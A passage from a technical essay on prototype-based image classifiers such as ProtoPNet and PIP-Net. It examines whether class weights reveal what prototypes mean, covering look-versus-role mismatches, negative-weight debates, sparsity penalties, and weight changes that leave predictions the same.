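For a zero close to the prototype, the prototype contributes almost nothing, and the other three determine the class. For a 7, it wrongly pushes the network towards 0, and the other prototypes must outweigh it for the network to predict "other". Deleting the prototype without retraining would increase the lead of "other" on every image that does not coincide exactly with it. García-Cuesta and colleagues did not try this, though it would have tested their claim directly.

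The rest of the weight table suggests why the network predicts "other". García-Cuesta and colleagues report that only the second prototype favours 0 and the remaining three favour "other", which they summarise as a faithfulness of 1/4. With such weights, only distance from the second prototype can put "other" ahead, since distance from each of the remaining three counts in favour of 0. The network would predict "other" for a 7 because the 7 is far from the one prototype that favours 0. Similarly, for Li and colleagues' test image of a 6, distance from the wrong digits supplied most of the winning score.

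The 66 percent in the text is for the shallow network, but the caption of the printed weights refers to the deep one, so the three-to-one count may not apply to both. The argument also assumes that the class scores contain no constant term, as in the paper's formula. A constant favouring "other" could leave that class ahead for images close to all four prototypes. Both points are difficult to check because, as one reviewer objected, the code was not available.

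García-Cuesta and colleagues are right that pictures of prototypes are not enough to explain a network's decisions, even though they misdescribe what this prototype does. A user who saw only the pictures would wrongly assume that closeness to this prototype favours 0.

### Why the entropy score does not detect the mismatch

For the prototype that looks like a 0, the shares are 0.66 and 0.34. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.274 + 0.367 = 0.641. Dividing by log 2 (0.693) gives 0.925, so the prototype scores about 0.075.

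The score is low because the weights are split nearly evenly, not because they conflict with the picture. If they gave 66 percent to 0 and 34 percent to "other", they would match the picture, but the score would still be 0.075. If they gave 99 percent to "other", they would conflict with the picture much more, yet the score would rise to 0.92. The formula does not use the picture, so it cannot measure whether the weights fit the picture.

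Shifting the columns of Li and colleagues' weight table by one would make the prototype that looks like a 0 favour 1, the one that looks like a 1 favour 2, and so on. Each of the fifteen prototypes would then favour a digit it does not resemble, but the score would still be about 0.97.

In the original table, the prototype that looks like a 2 and favours 7 has the lowest score of the fifteen, at 0.57, with 60 percent for class 7, 30 percent for class 8 and 7 percent for class 2. So a low score can be a reason to look more closely at a prototype. But the next lowest score, 0.92, belongs to another prototype that looks like a 2, and its weights match its picture.

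A reviewer also objected that the score measures overall sharpness, not whether each prototype is faithful to a class. García-Cuesta and colleagues concede in the paper that the score does not reveal individual inconsistencies. The reviewer suggested comparing each prototype's top class with the classes of its nearest images. For the prototype in question, the top class is "other" but the twelve nearest images are all zeros, so the comparison would reveal the conflict without anyone having to judge a picture.

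### How far the evidence reaches

In their July 2025 preprint, García-Cuesta and colleagues called the mismatch a structural paradox "inherent to the architecture itself". In the published version, they say only that it is potentially intrinsic to the architecture or its design. A reviewer had called the claim of a structural paradox under-supported, because MNIST is visually simple and the field has harder standard tests, such as the bird photographs used for ProtoPNet.

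The experiments show that a mismatch can occur in an accurate network, so training does not always make look and role agree. They do not show how often mismatches occur. The main example is one prototype out of four, and García-Cuesta and colleagues say that it is representative of other cases that people inspected, but they give no count. The network was also unusual because its prototypes were copied from elsewhere and stayed fixed during training. In Li and colleagues' network, where the prototypes and weights were learned together, look and role matched for 14 of 15 prototypes. García-Cuesta and colleagues also say in their abstract that someone could manipulate prototypes deliberately, but they do not try this in any of their three experiments.

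Another digit network has a prototype with a role but no recognisable look. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) describes a test on digit images with three channels, where the second channel matters for even digits and the third for odd ones. The learned weights reflect this division well. The prototype that most often scores highest shows the matching digit for 1, 3, 7 and 9, but for 5 it is a blank patch of empty pixels from a training image. The weights show that this patch counts towards 5, but the reason isn't clear from the weights or the picture.

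The best estimate of how often mismatches occur outside digits comes from medicine. In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) trained ProtoPNet and two related networks to classify mammograms as benign or malignant. For each prototype, they took the ten training patches that activated it most and checked whether any contained the centre of an abnormality marked by experts. If so, they labelled the prototype with the most common type of abnormality among those patches. They then found whether that type is more often benign or malignant in the dataset, and checked whether the prototype's highest weight was for the same class.

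The two agreed for 52 percent of these prototypes in ProtoPNet, and for 61 and 65 percent in the other two networks. Pathak and colleagues summarise this as most prototypes being associated with the correct class, but with two classes, chance alone would produce agreement half the time. The weights may not account for all of the disagreement, since many prototypes may have no clear look. On average, only about two to four of a prototype's ten patches showed its assigned type, even when the only types were masses and calcifications.

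### Weights as an audit

Defenders of the weights can reasonably reply to García-Cuesta and colleagues that the weights exposed the mismatch. The picture showed a 0, the nearest images were zeros and the predictions were correct, so nothing else in the usual display would have raised suspicion. One reviewer made a similar point about the prototype that looks like an 8 or 9 but favours 0, calling the discrepancy a possible "bonus" of the method because such discrepancies may reveal which inputs the classifier is likely to misinterpret.

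On this view, the weights can be used to check whether a prototype's look matches its role. One person records which class each prototype resembles, without seeing the weights, and another compares the answers with the classes that the weights favour. García-Cuesta and colleagues call for auditing tools that detect contradictory associations, but say that checking the associations by hand is impractical because there are so many distances. Their own example has only eight weights, which is few enough to check by hand. Checking by hand is much harder for ProtoPNet's 2,000 bird prototypes, many of which show a patch of wing or head that few people could assign to a species. Pathak and colleagues' check needs no human judge, but it requires images in which experts have already marked the relevant parts.

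An audit of this kind finds only conflicts between look and role. If a prototype shows a patch of sky and its weight favours the seagull class, someone still has to notice that the sky is not part of the bird. *But that's not why* (2022) used pixel-level annotations to separate a bird classifier's prototypes into those on the bird and those off it. Large weights were more common for prototypes on the bird, with a peak at about 1.2, but some prototypes off the bird had substantial weights too. Once the misplaced prototypes had been identified from the annotations, the weights were useful for finding out which of them mattered.

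A person can also act on what an audit finds. Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of some bird species, so that the classifier could learn to recognise the squares instead of the birds. They asked 31 people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. The participants worked from the pictures, and the software adjusted the weights so that the model no longer used the deleted prototypes. Computing a corrected model took 2.1 minutes on average.

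## The case for restricting the weights so that they can be read

In Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, participants judged pictures and software handled the weights. Checking the weights of a bird classifier by hand would mean looking at 400,000 of them. Some designers therefore restrict the weights during training so that most are zero and each of the others is easy to interpret. These designers disagree about whether any of the remaining weights should be negative.

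### How ProtoPNet discourages negative weights

In the last stage of ProtoPNet's training, Chen and colleagues push the weights for other classes from −0.5 towards 0. To do so, the network minimises

classification error + λ · (sum of |w| over all weights between a prototype and another class)

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. This is an L1 penalty, which means that it grows with the absolute value of each weight. It pulls a weight of −0.01 towards zero as hard as a weight of −0.5, so a weight survives only if it reduces the classification error by enough to pay for itself. A penalty on squared weights would weaken near zero and leave many small weights behind. The weights between prototypes and their own classes, which start at 1, carry no penalty.

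Chen and colleagues want to limit reasoning of the form "not A, therefore B". A ProtoPNet similarity is never negative, so a negative weight can only lower a class's score, and B loses fewer points when an image does not resemble A. For example, suppose species B has a weight of 1 on its own prototype and −2 on a prototype of species A. An image with activations of 1.0 for B's prototype and 0.1 for A's gives B a score of 0.8. If the activation for A's prototype rises to 0.5, B's score falls to 0, although the image resembles B as much as before. A reader therefore has to look at other species' prototypes as well to understand B's score.

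### Keeping negative weights on purpose

Gurmail Singh and Kin-Choong Yow took the opposite view in NP-ProtoPNet, a 2021 variant for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Narayanan and Bergen (2024), in *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences*, explain that the network can reject a class because the image lacks matching patterns, and that it weighs positive and negative reasoning equally. They also note that the negative reasoning can dominate. The network may choose class D with only mild confidence that an image looks like D, because it has high confidence that the image does not look like A, B or C. But they think negative reasoning could help where the absence of a crucial pattern matters, and suggest predicting extreme weather as a possible use.

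In *Object or Background*, Singh and Yow (2021) keep negative weights in Ps-ProtoPNet, a follow-up network for CT scans. They set each prototype's weight for its own class to 1 and its weight for other classes to a value between −1 and −0.1. They skip ProtoPNet's last stage so that training cannot remove the negative weights. They want the network to show which parts of a scan look like a prototype and which do not.

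The network in their worked example has ten prototypes for each of three classes, and the weight between a prototype and any class other than its own is −1. To show what these negative weights do, the table compares the published scores for one COVID-19 scan with the scores that the same activations would give if those weights were 0.

| Class | Score with −1 for other classes | Score with 0 for other classes |
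|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 0.5744 | 0.5789 |
| Normal | −0.5790 | 0.0022 |
| Pneumonia | −0.5787 | 0.0023 |

The ranking is the same in both columns. The negative weights exactly double the gaps between the scores, which raises the probability of COVID-19 after softmax from about 47 to 61 percent. Equal negative weights stretch all the gaps by the same factor for any image, so in this network negative reasoning changes the confidence of the prediction but never the predicted class. ProtoPNet's starting weights work the same way and give the same probabilities as weights of 1.5 and 0. Negative weights can change the predicted class only if they differ from one another, as they usually do after training.

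Singh and Yow report higher accuracy for the networks that keep negative weights. With the same type of encoder, NP-ProtoPNet classified 98.23 percent of 25,658 CT scans correctly and ProtoPNet 90.84 percent. If NP-ProtoPNet's "equal" combination means weights of 1 and −1, the negative weights don't change how the finished network ranks the classes, so the difference more likely comes from larger gaps between scores during training, which affect what the encoder learns, or from skipping the last training stage. Ps-ProtoPNet reached 98.83 percent, but it also used larger prototypes, so its result is even weaker evidence about the effect of negative weights.

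### Negative weights that return during training

A penalty discourages negative weights but does not rule them out. Schlinge and colleagues retrained ProtoPNet and ProtoPool on four datasets and counted the weights. They started ProtoPNet's weights for other classes at 0 because they could not get most of them to zero when starting from −0.5. Chen and colleagues' last training stage is a convex problem, so the starting point should not affect the final loss if training runs to completion. The optimisation therefore probably stopped too early.

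Negative weights appeared in the last stage even when the weights started at 0. The table shows averages over four training runs and excludes weights smaller than 0.001.

| Dataset | Zero weights, ProtoPNet | Negative weights per positive weight, ProtoPNet | Negative weights per positive weight, ProtoPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 99.3% | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Car models | 99.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
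| Animals on varied backgrounds | 60.3% | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Animal attributes | 18.3% | 0.95 | 0.24 |

For birds, about one in five of ProtoPNet's remaining weights was negative. For animal attributes, such as a visible colour or body part, most weights were nonzero, and nearly half of these were negative. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that the network learns intricate negative relations in the last stage to improve its predictions.

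An image in this last dataset can have several attributes at once, so training needs a different loss. Schlinge and colleagues avoided binary cross-entropy, a common choice, because it tends to produce negative weights for labels that are absent from an image. They did not measure this, but the arithmetic supports it. Binary cross-entropy converts each score into a separate probability, with a score of 0 giving 50 percent. A probability below 50 percent therefore requires a negative score, which only negative weights can produce because the similarities are non-negative and there is no constant term. Schlinge and colleagues instead used a margin loss, which only requires labels present in the image to score higher than absent ones. ProtoPNet still learned almost as many negative weights as positive ones.

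### PIP-Net's score sheet

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) replaced the penalty with a rule that no class weight may fall below zero. Its encoder produces a list of numbers for each patch of a photograph, and each position in that list serves as a prototype, so there are no separate prototype vectors. One version of the encoder produces a 26 by 26 grid of patches with 768 numbers each, which gives 768 prototypes. A softmax makes the numbers for each patch add up to 1, which encourages the network to assign each patch to a single prototype. A prototype's activation is its highest value anywhere on the grid, so it ranges from 0 (absent) to 1 (clearly present).

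To compute a class's score, the model multiplies each prototype's activation by its weight for that class and adds the results. Nauta and colleagues compare this to a scoring sheet, because each prototype found in the image adds points to certain classes and never subtracts any. If a cat breed has weights of 5 and 3 on two prototypes with activations of 0.9 and 1.0, its score is 4.5 + 3.0 = 7.5.

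With no negative weights and no constant term, a score near zero means the network detected nothing relevant to that class. If all scores are near zero, PIP-Net can abstain. Nauta and colleagues tested this on a network trained on cat and dog breeds. With thresholds that accepted 95 percent of pet photographs, the network classified 0.9 percent of car photographs and 12.9 percent of bird photographs as pets.

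To make most weights zero, Nauta and colleagues changed how training turns scores into probabilities. If s is the weighted sum for a class, the softmax receives log(s² + 1) instead of s. Since e raised to that power is s² + 1, the probability of class k becomes

p(k) = (s(k)² + 1) / (sum of s² + 1 over all classes)

They give an example in which three classes score 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1. Ordinary softmax already gives the second class 98.3 percent, so lowering the other scores improves the training result little, and weights on irrelevant prototypes can remain. The new formula gives the second class 84.6 percent and the third 10.6 percent, which creates more pressure during training to remove the weights that support the third. After training, the network uses the plain sums.

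In an ordinary softmax classifier, a ban on negative weights need not change any prediction, because adding the same constant to all of a prototype's class weights does not change the probabilities. Under PIP-Net's formula, adding a constant does change the probabilities, so the ban does restrict the classifier.

PIP-Net was 84.3 percent accurate on the 200 bird species, and 99.3 percent of its weights were zero. That leaves about 1,100 non-zero weights, or five to six per species. An average prediction involved ten prototypes. Four of them counted towards the predicted species, and a person could check those four contributions in a minute or two.

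Schlinge and colleagues also tested PIP-Net, which was more accurate than ProtoPNet on all four of their datasets, and they conclude that the ban on negative weights does not hurt performance. However, PIP-Net's encoder also learns differently, which could hide a loss of accuracy from the ban. Training PIP-Net with and without the ban would test this directly.

### A perfect weight for "sun or dog"

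Nauta and colleagues use a toy example to show that a readable weight is not enough. They relabelled clip-art scenes so that one class contains every scene with a sun or a dog and the other contains the rest. People would expect a network to learn one prototype for the sun and another for the dog. But ProtoPNet and similar networks pull images of the same class towards the same prototypes, so they could learn a single prototype that responds to both. Nauta and colleagues present this as a possibility and report no experiment on it.

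Suppose this prototype has an activation of 1 when a scene contains a sun or a dog and 0 otherwise, with a weight of 1 for the class "sun or dog" and 0 for "neither". Its row of weights is as simple as possible, with one non-zero entry, which is positive, and the prototype separates the two classes without error. Yet it doesn't stand for any single thing that a person would recognise in the pictures. If its displayed example happens to show a dog, a user will conclude that the network detects dogs and will be puzzled when it gives the same score to a scene with a sun but no dog.

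A strong push for sparsity can make one prototype more likely to cover two objects, since sharing the prototype saves a weight. Nauta and colleagues note that such sharing is especially likely when training pushes a network to use few prototypes.

The example also shows a drawback of banning negative weights. The class "neither" is defined by what is missing, so it may have no prototype of its own. A network that only adds points would then have to treat a score of zero as an answer to recognise it. A healthy lung scan poses a similar problem if it is distinguished mainly by the absence of disease. This problem is the best argument for Singh and Yow's side of the dispute.

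### Pretraining without class labels

PIP-Net's remedy for merged prototypes concerns the activations, not the weights. Before the network sees any class labels, Nauta and colleagues train the encoder for ten rounds on pairs of altered copies of the same image. The alterations are ones that a person would consider unimportant. If z′ and z″ are the lists of numbers for the same patch in the two copies, the network minimises

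the average, over all patches, of −log(z′ · z″)

The dot product z′ · z″ is 1, and the loss 0, only when the network assigns the patch entirely to the same prototype in both copies. If it splits the patch evenly between the same two prototypes in both copies, the dot product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it assigns the two copies to different prototypes, the loss is very large. Training therefore favors assigning each patch to a single prototype that stays the same across copies. Assigning every patch of every image to one prototype would also bring this loss to 0, so a second loss requires each prototype to appear at least once in every batch of images.

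A sun and a dog look different, and at this stage the network has no information that they belong together. Class labels are first used in the next stage, which trains the whole network for another 60 rounds and keeps both pretraining losses.

Nauta and colleagues tested the result on bird photographs in which people had marked the centres of body parts. For each prototype, they took the ten images with the highest activation, cut out the best-matching 32-by-32-pixel patch from each, and measured purity, the share of patches that contained the same part. A prototype whose ten patches all contain the centre of an eye has a purity of 1.

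| Network | Encoder | Purity on test images |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 0.36 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net, pretraining only | ResNet | 0.29 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, pretraining only | ConvNeXt | 0.60 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 0.93 |

PIP-Net's high score of 0.93 depends heavily on ConvNeXt, a newer type of encoder. With the same type of encoder as the older networks, PIP-Net reaches 0.65, compared with ProtoPNet's 0.46. Both versions of PIP-Net restrict the weights in the same way, so the restrictions cannot explain the difference between 0.65 and 0.93.

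The results after pretraining alone are harder to reconcile with the sun-or-dog explanation. If class labels tend to merge unrelated objects, purity should fall once the model is trained with them, but it rose sharply with both encoders. This may be because pretraining also produces prototypes for sky, leaves and other things that are not bird parts, and training with class labels then removes many of these from the set used to measure purity.

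Purity also measures something narrower than meaning. Nauta and colleagues point out that a prototype that responds to anything bright blue may be clear to a person but still score low. A prototype that always lands on the beak scores 1 whether it responds to the beak's colour, its shape or its outline against the sky.

### Sparse and non-negative weights since 2025

Newer networks combine restricted weights with large pretrained encoders. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me why*, trained a small classifier, ProtoFM, on top of an encoder that they left unchanged. ProtoFM's weights cannot be negative, and its sparsity penalty applies to the contributions instead of the weights alone. The main part of the penalty is

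(sum of the absolute contributions)² / (sum of the squared contributions)

This measure equals 1 for a single contribution and 4 for four equal ones, so it is a rough count of the contributions that matter. One version of ProtoFM was 86.3 percent accurate on the bird photographs with only 74 prototypes, about six of which mattered in a typical prediction. Turbé and colleagues say that the positive weights make the model easier to interpret, and that its explanations are better overall than those of earlier prototype networks.

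They also propose that every explanation should state how much of the class score the displayed prototypes account for. They found that in many networks the three or four displayed prototypes contribute less than half. This share is easy to understand only if no contribution is negative. If a score of 3 comes from contributions of 5, 4 and −6, the first two make up 300 percent of it. Non-negative weights prevent this as long as the activations are also non-negative, as they are in PIP-Net. ProtoFM uses cosine similarity, which can in principle be negative.

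Turbé and colleagues removed one part of ProtoFM's training at a time, using images of computer-generated birds whose parts were known exactly. Without the sparsity penalty, a prediction involved nine prototypes instead of six, and consistency, a score for whether a prototype matches the same part across images, fell from 0.65 to 0.58. When they removed either of two losses that shape how patches are assigned to prototypes, consistency fell to about 0.4. So the penalty mainly shortened the explanations, while how consistently prototypes matched particular parts depended much more on how the network learned its activations.

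PIP-Net's prototypes were more consistent than ProtoFM's on these birds, but PIP-Net scored zero on a test of whether its explanations pick out the parts that distinguish one class from another. So even a short list of positive contributions from consistent prototypes can point a user to the wrong parts of the image.

*Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* describes each class score in its gazelle classifier as "an exact, additive sum of supporting prototype evidence". The network has 96 prototypes and two classes, and most of the prototypes shown have a weight of 0 for one of the sexes. The most influential ones respond to the horns, neck and body, but three prototypes respond to the habitat, since males and females tend to appear at different camera sites. The weights don't distinguish habitat prototypes from horn prototypes, so someone had to find these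 three by looking at pictures. The weights and activations showed that the three had little influence, and refitting the classifier without them lowered its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both sexes equally, only from 0.878 to 0.874.

Each gazelle prototype is also a set of several vectors, and its activation is the average of their matches. Suppose a prototype has two vectors for the horns and two for the neck. Its activation is 0.4 if both horn vectors match at 0.8 and the neck is hidden, so that its vectors match at 0. The activation is also 0.4 if all four vectors match weakly, at 0.4 each. The prototype therefore contributes the same amount for an image with clearly visible horns as for one that only vaguely resembles it overall.

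## Whether the network's behaviour fixes its weights

A short list of non-negative weights is easier to read than ProtoPNet's full table, but inferring what prototypes mean from either one assumes that the weights could not easily have been different. If a second set of weights gives the same prediction for every image but suggests a different interpretation, the predictions are no reason to prefer either interpretation, and we cannot tell from a single weight what its prototype means.

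There are at least three ways to change a prototype network's weights without changing its predictions. The worked examples below derive all three from the formulas for distance, class score and softmax, not from experiments.

### Shifting one prototype's weights

Adding the same number to a prototype's weight for every class can change what the prototype seems to mean without changing the softmax probabilities. Suppose a prototype's activation is a similarity, as in ProtoPNet, and its weights for classes A, B and C are 0, 0 and −3. A reader would call the prototype evidence against C. Adding 3 to each weight gives 3, 3 and 0, which looks like evidence for A and B. The probabilities stay the same because every class score rises by 3 times the activation, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. With an activation of 1 and no other contributions, both sets of weights give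 A and B 48.8 percent each and C 2.4 percent.

This problem also arises in ordinary regression. In *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010) point out that the data cannot determine a softmax model's coefficients without a further constraint, because subtracting the same amounts from every class's coefficients leaves the probabilities unchanged.

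The same shift can remove every negative weight from a table. In Li and colleagues' digit network, the prototype that looks like a 2 but favours class 7 has weights of −4.82 for class 7, −4.14 for class 8, −2.69 for class 2 and +4.95 for class 9. Adding 4.82 to its whole row changes these to 0, 0.68, 2.13 and 9.77. Subtracting 4.95 changes them to −9.77, −9.09, −7.64 and 0, and makes the weights for the other six classes negative. The gap of 9.77 between the weights for 7 and 9 is the same in all three versions, and the predictions determine it. Li and colleagues, however, base their interpretation on the "strong negative weight connections" with 7 and 8, and the predictions don't determine how negative those weights are.

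In ProtoPNet, adding 0.5 to all the starting weights reduces the penalty on weights for other classes to zero and changes no prediction. So the "not A, therefore B" reasoning can disappear from the table of weights without any change in the network's behaviour.

A shift does change the probabilities if the network computes them from the scores differently. During training, PIP-Net applies softmax to log(s² + 1), where s is the class score. If one prototype has an activation of 1 and weights of 1 and 0 for two classes, the first class gets 67 percent. Adding 1 to both weights makes that 71 percent, and adding 3 makes it 63 percent. After training, PIP-Net compares the plain sums, so a shift would not change the ranking of the classes. But Nauta and colleagues also use near-zero scores as a signal to abstain, and a shift would make that signal unusable. Shifts also change the predictions of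 networks that compute a separate probability for each label.

### Stretching the latent space

Suppose we double the coordinates of every encoded image and prototype in a network that uses raw distances. All squared distances become four times as large. Dividing the class weights by four restores every contribution, and so every score and probability. If the decoder halves its input first, the decoded pictures also stay the same.

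García-Cuesta and colleagues' entropy score changes with the scale of the weights, though not with shifts. In the digit network, the prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for class 0 and scores almost exactly 1. If the latent space were five times as wide and the weights were divided by 25, that weight would be about −1.03 and the prototype would score about 0.04. A user would see the same pictures and predictions either way.

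Real networks are not completely free to stretch distances. Li and colleagues' encoder ends in a sigmoid function, which keeps each of an encoded image's 40 coordinates between 0 and 1, though the images can still crowd into a small part of that range. ProtoPNet's similarity formula contains fixed constants, so no single change to the weights makes up for a change in all the distances. With cosine similarity, stretching has no effect because only angles matter.

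The training loss can also favour one scale over another. R1 and R2, the terms that keep prototypes and encoded images close together, are averages of squared distances, so halving all distances in the latent space divides both by four. Li and colleagues' loss function has no penalty on the class weights, so training can lower the loss by shrinking distances and enlarging weights. This may be one reason their weights are so large. It can't be the whole explanation, because García-Cuesta and colleagues' weights came out flatter even though they multiply R1 and R2 by 0.5, where Li and colleagues use 0.05.

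### More prototypes than the space needs

The third way to change the weights exists because distances to different prototypes are not independent of one another. If z is the encoded image and p is a prototype, the squared distance between them expands to

‖z − p‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 p·z + ‖p‖²

*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) uses this expansion for a classifier with one prototype per class. Every class score contains the same −‖z‖² term, which cancels in the softmax, so the classifier is equivalent to a linear one.

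In Li and colleagues' network, a class score adds up many distances with different weights. If wⱼ is the class's weight on prototype pⱼ, the score becomes

score = S·‖z‖² − 2 V·z + C

where S is the sum of the weights, V is the sum of the vectors wⱼpⱼ, and C is the sum of the numbers wⱼ‖pⱼ‖². The score is therefore a quadratic function of the latent vector. In a latent space of q dimensions, S and C are single numbers and V contains q numbers, so the weights affect the score only through q + 2 numbers. Two sets of weights that agree on these numbers give the same score for every possible image.

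The simplest case has one dimension and prototypes at 0, 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 1, −3, 3 and −1 give

z² − 3(z − 1)² + 3(z − 2)² − (z − 3)² = 0

for every z. Adding any multiple of (1, −3, 3, −1) to a class's weights therefore changes none of its scores. For example, adding three times this pattern to the weights (−2, 1, 1, 1) gives (1, −8, 10, −2).

| Position of the image | Score with (−2, 1, 1, 1) | Score with (1, −8, 10, −2) |
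|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −6 | −6 |
| 3 | −13 | −13 |

With raw distances, a negative weight indicates that the class is associated with the prototype. The first set of weights suggests that the class is associated with the prototype at 0. The second suggests that the prototype at 0 counts against the class and the one at 1 counts strongly for it. None of the four numbers in the pattern is zero, so adding a suitable multiple of the pattern can give any one weight either sign, though it also changes the other three.

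Different classes can receive different multiples, so unlike a shift, this change can alter the differences between the classes' weights. A prototype's class role can then reverse while the network's predictions stay the same. So far, the role has meant the class that gains when an image moves closer to one prototype and its distances to the others don't change. On a line with four prototypes, no image can move that way, because changing its distance to one prototype changes its distances to the others.

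This freedom exists whenever there are more than q + 2 prototypes in q dimensions. Fewer can be enough if they are in special positions. For example, if four prototypes are at the corners of a rectangle, the squared distances from any point to one pair of opposite corners have the same sum as those to the other pair. Adding (1, −1, 1, −1) to a class's weights, in order around the rectangle, therefore doesn't change the network's output.

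Li and colleagues use 15 prototypes in 40 dimensions, well below the 43 that would guarantee that a class's weights can change without changing its score. Unless the prototypes are in a special position, changing the weights will change the score somewhere in the latent space. But images of digits may fill only a small part of that space, and on those images some of the 15 distances could rise and fall almost together. Some changes to the weights would then barely affect the scores for those images.

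García-Cuesta and colleagues' networks fall on both sides of the limit. The single-layer network in their second experiment has 15 frozen prototypes in 10 dimensions, three more than q + 2. One of its prototypes looks like an 8 or a 9 but favours 0. This is weak evidence of a mismatch, because other weights would produce the same predictions and could give that prototype a different role. Their main example, the clear 0 whose weights favour "other", comes from a network with only four prototypes in 10 dimensions. The objection does not apply there unless the four prototypes are in a special position.

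### Prototypes as coordinates

In q dimensions, the distances from a point to q + 1 well-placed prototypes locate it exactly, so any further distance can be calculated from them. García-Cuesta and colleagues use a similar fact to turn distances back into latent vectors, and for this purpose they give every layer of the network in their first experiment at least as many prototypes as dimensions. Prototypes used this way serve as reference points for a coordinate system and don't have to resemble anything.

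Older classification methods use landmarks explicitly. In a dissimilarity representation, each object is described by its distances to selected prototypes. According to *The Approximation of the Dissimilarity Projection* (2015), choosing these prototypes at random had proved useful for classification under certain assumptions.

In a control experiment by García-Cuesta and colleagues, random frozen prototypes did about as well as trained ones. Once a network has at least q + 2 prototypes in general position, suitable weights can produce any values of S, V and C, whatever the prototypes are. Fifteen random vectors in 10 dimensions therefore allow exactly the same classifiers as fifteen trained ones, even with the encoder unchanged, so the random prototypes were bound to match the trained ones in accuracy unless training went badly. The result fits the view that prototypes carry little meaning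 in themselves, but it would have been the same if the trained prototypes had been perfect pictures of digits.

### How far ProtoPNet's weights can move

ProtoPNet has far more prototypes than latent dimensions, but its activations are not plain squared distances. It takes a logarithm and then the best match among 49 patches, so the exact identity no longer holds. The remaining freedom in the weights has to be measured, and Donnelly and colleagues provide the best evidence.

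The analysis starts from a trained ProtoPNet with cosine similarity and keeps its encoder and prototypes fixed. It also sets every weight between a prototype and a class other than its own to zero, which leaves one weight per prototype. These choices rule out both shifting and stretching, so any remaining freedom has another source.

With everything else fixed, the training loss has a single lowest value, reached at a best set of weights w*. Donnelly and colleagues then look for all the weights whose loss is at most 10 percent higher. They approximate the loss near w* by a quadratic formula, which gives the condition

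½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ allowed increase in loss

where H is a matrix that describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The weights that meet this condition fill an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere centred on w*. It is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and long where the loss hardly changes. Researchers call a collection of nearly equally good models like this a Rashomon set.

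Suppose two prototypes of one species respond to nearly the same photographs, and the loss is lowest when both weights are 1. In this invented example, the loss rises by 10 times the square of any change in the weights' sum, but by only 0.01 times the square of any change in their difference. If the loss may rise by 0.05, the sum must stay between about 1.93 and 2.07, but each weight can be anywhere from about −0.12 to 2.12. The data show that the two prototypes together support the species, but they don't determine how that support is divided between them, or even whether both weights are positive.

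Donnelly and colleagues tested 18 combinations of three datasets (birds, cars and dogs) and six encoders. In each, they removed up to 100 random prototypes one at a time, each time moving to a part of the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. Test accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. In the opposite test, they required up to 100 random prototypes to have a weight above the model's average, and accuracy again held up. They stopped early whenever no further prototype could meet the requirement, but the paper reports how often this happened only as "n".

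These tests show that, for many prototypes, the classifier can have the same accuracy whether the weight is zero or above the average. They don't show that most of the weights could change at once, because a hundred prototypes is a small part of a bird classifier that has between 8 and 16 for each of 200 species.

When one weight is set to zero, the remaining weights have to change to compensate. In the experiment where people removed prototypes that had learned to recognise coloured squares, they removed about 81 on average. Setting those prototypes' weights to zero and leaving the others alone lowered validation accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. Choosing new weights from the ellipsoid lowered it by only 0.5 points.

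Compensation also explains why the weight on prototype 415 roughly doubled without prototype 414. In another example, a least auklet, removing one prototype raised the weight on another from 5.014 to 9.029. If the size of a weight measured how typical a prototype is of its species, the other prototype would have become nearly twice as typical because the first was removed.

Models with nearly the same loss don't necessarily give the same answer for every photograph, so this evidence concerns average performance and is weaker than the exact identities above. But it probably understates how much the weights can vary at a similar loss. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that varying only the last layer explores a small part of the possible models. Retraining the encoder would produce many more, but their prototypes would also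 differ, and it would be harder to say which weights to compare.

### Whether the training settles the matter

Those who use class weights to interpret prototypes can reply that a user has one trained network, and its class scores come from its actual weights. A description of those weights can still be true even if different weights would produce the same output.

This is right about the computation. If the weight on a prototype is −3, the network does multiply the activation by −3. But anyone who claims that the prototype means "not C" also has to explain why it should mean something else in a classifier that behaves identically but has weights of 3, 3 and 0.

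The defenders can add that training does not arrive at one of the alternatives at random. Most training penalises large weights, which is called regularisation, and Friedman and colleagues show that this resolves the ambiguity in a softmax model. A penalty on squared weights shifts each row to a mean of zero, while a penalty on absolute values shifts it to a median of zero.

For the weights 0, 0 and −3, the penalties select different versions:

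| Rule for choosing the weights | A | B | C | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squares | 1 | 1 | −2 | for A and B, against C |
| Smallest sum of absolute values | 0 | 0 | −3 | against C |
| Smallest sum with no negative weights | 3 | 3 | 0 | for A and B |

So regularisation does fix the weights, but it does this by favouring small ones, and their interpretation depends on how the designer chose to measure size.

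The choice of penalty also affects how weight is divided among duplicate prototypes. Friedman and colleagues explain that if several inputs are identical, a penalty on squares gives them equal shares of the weight that one would have had alone. A penalty on absolute values tends to give weight to only one of several closely related inputs. Given two almost identical beak prototypes, the first penalty would make both look moderately important, and the second could make one look irrelevant. Li and colleagues' cost function doesn't penalise the class weights, so the level of each row in their network depends on the starting values and the course of training.

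### Readings that survive

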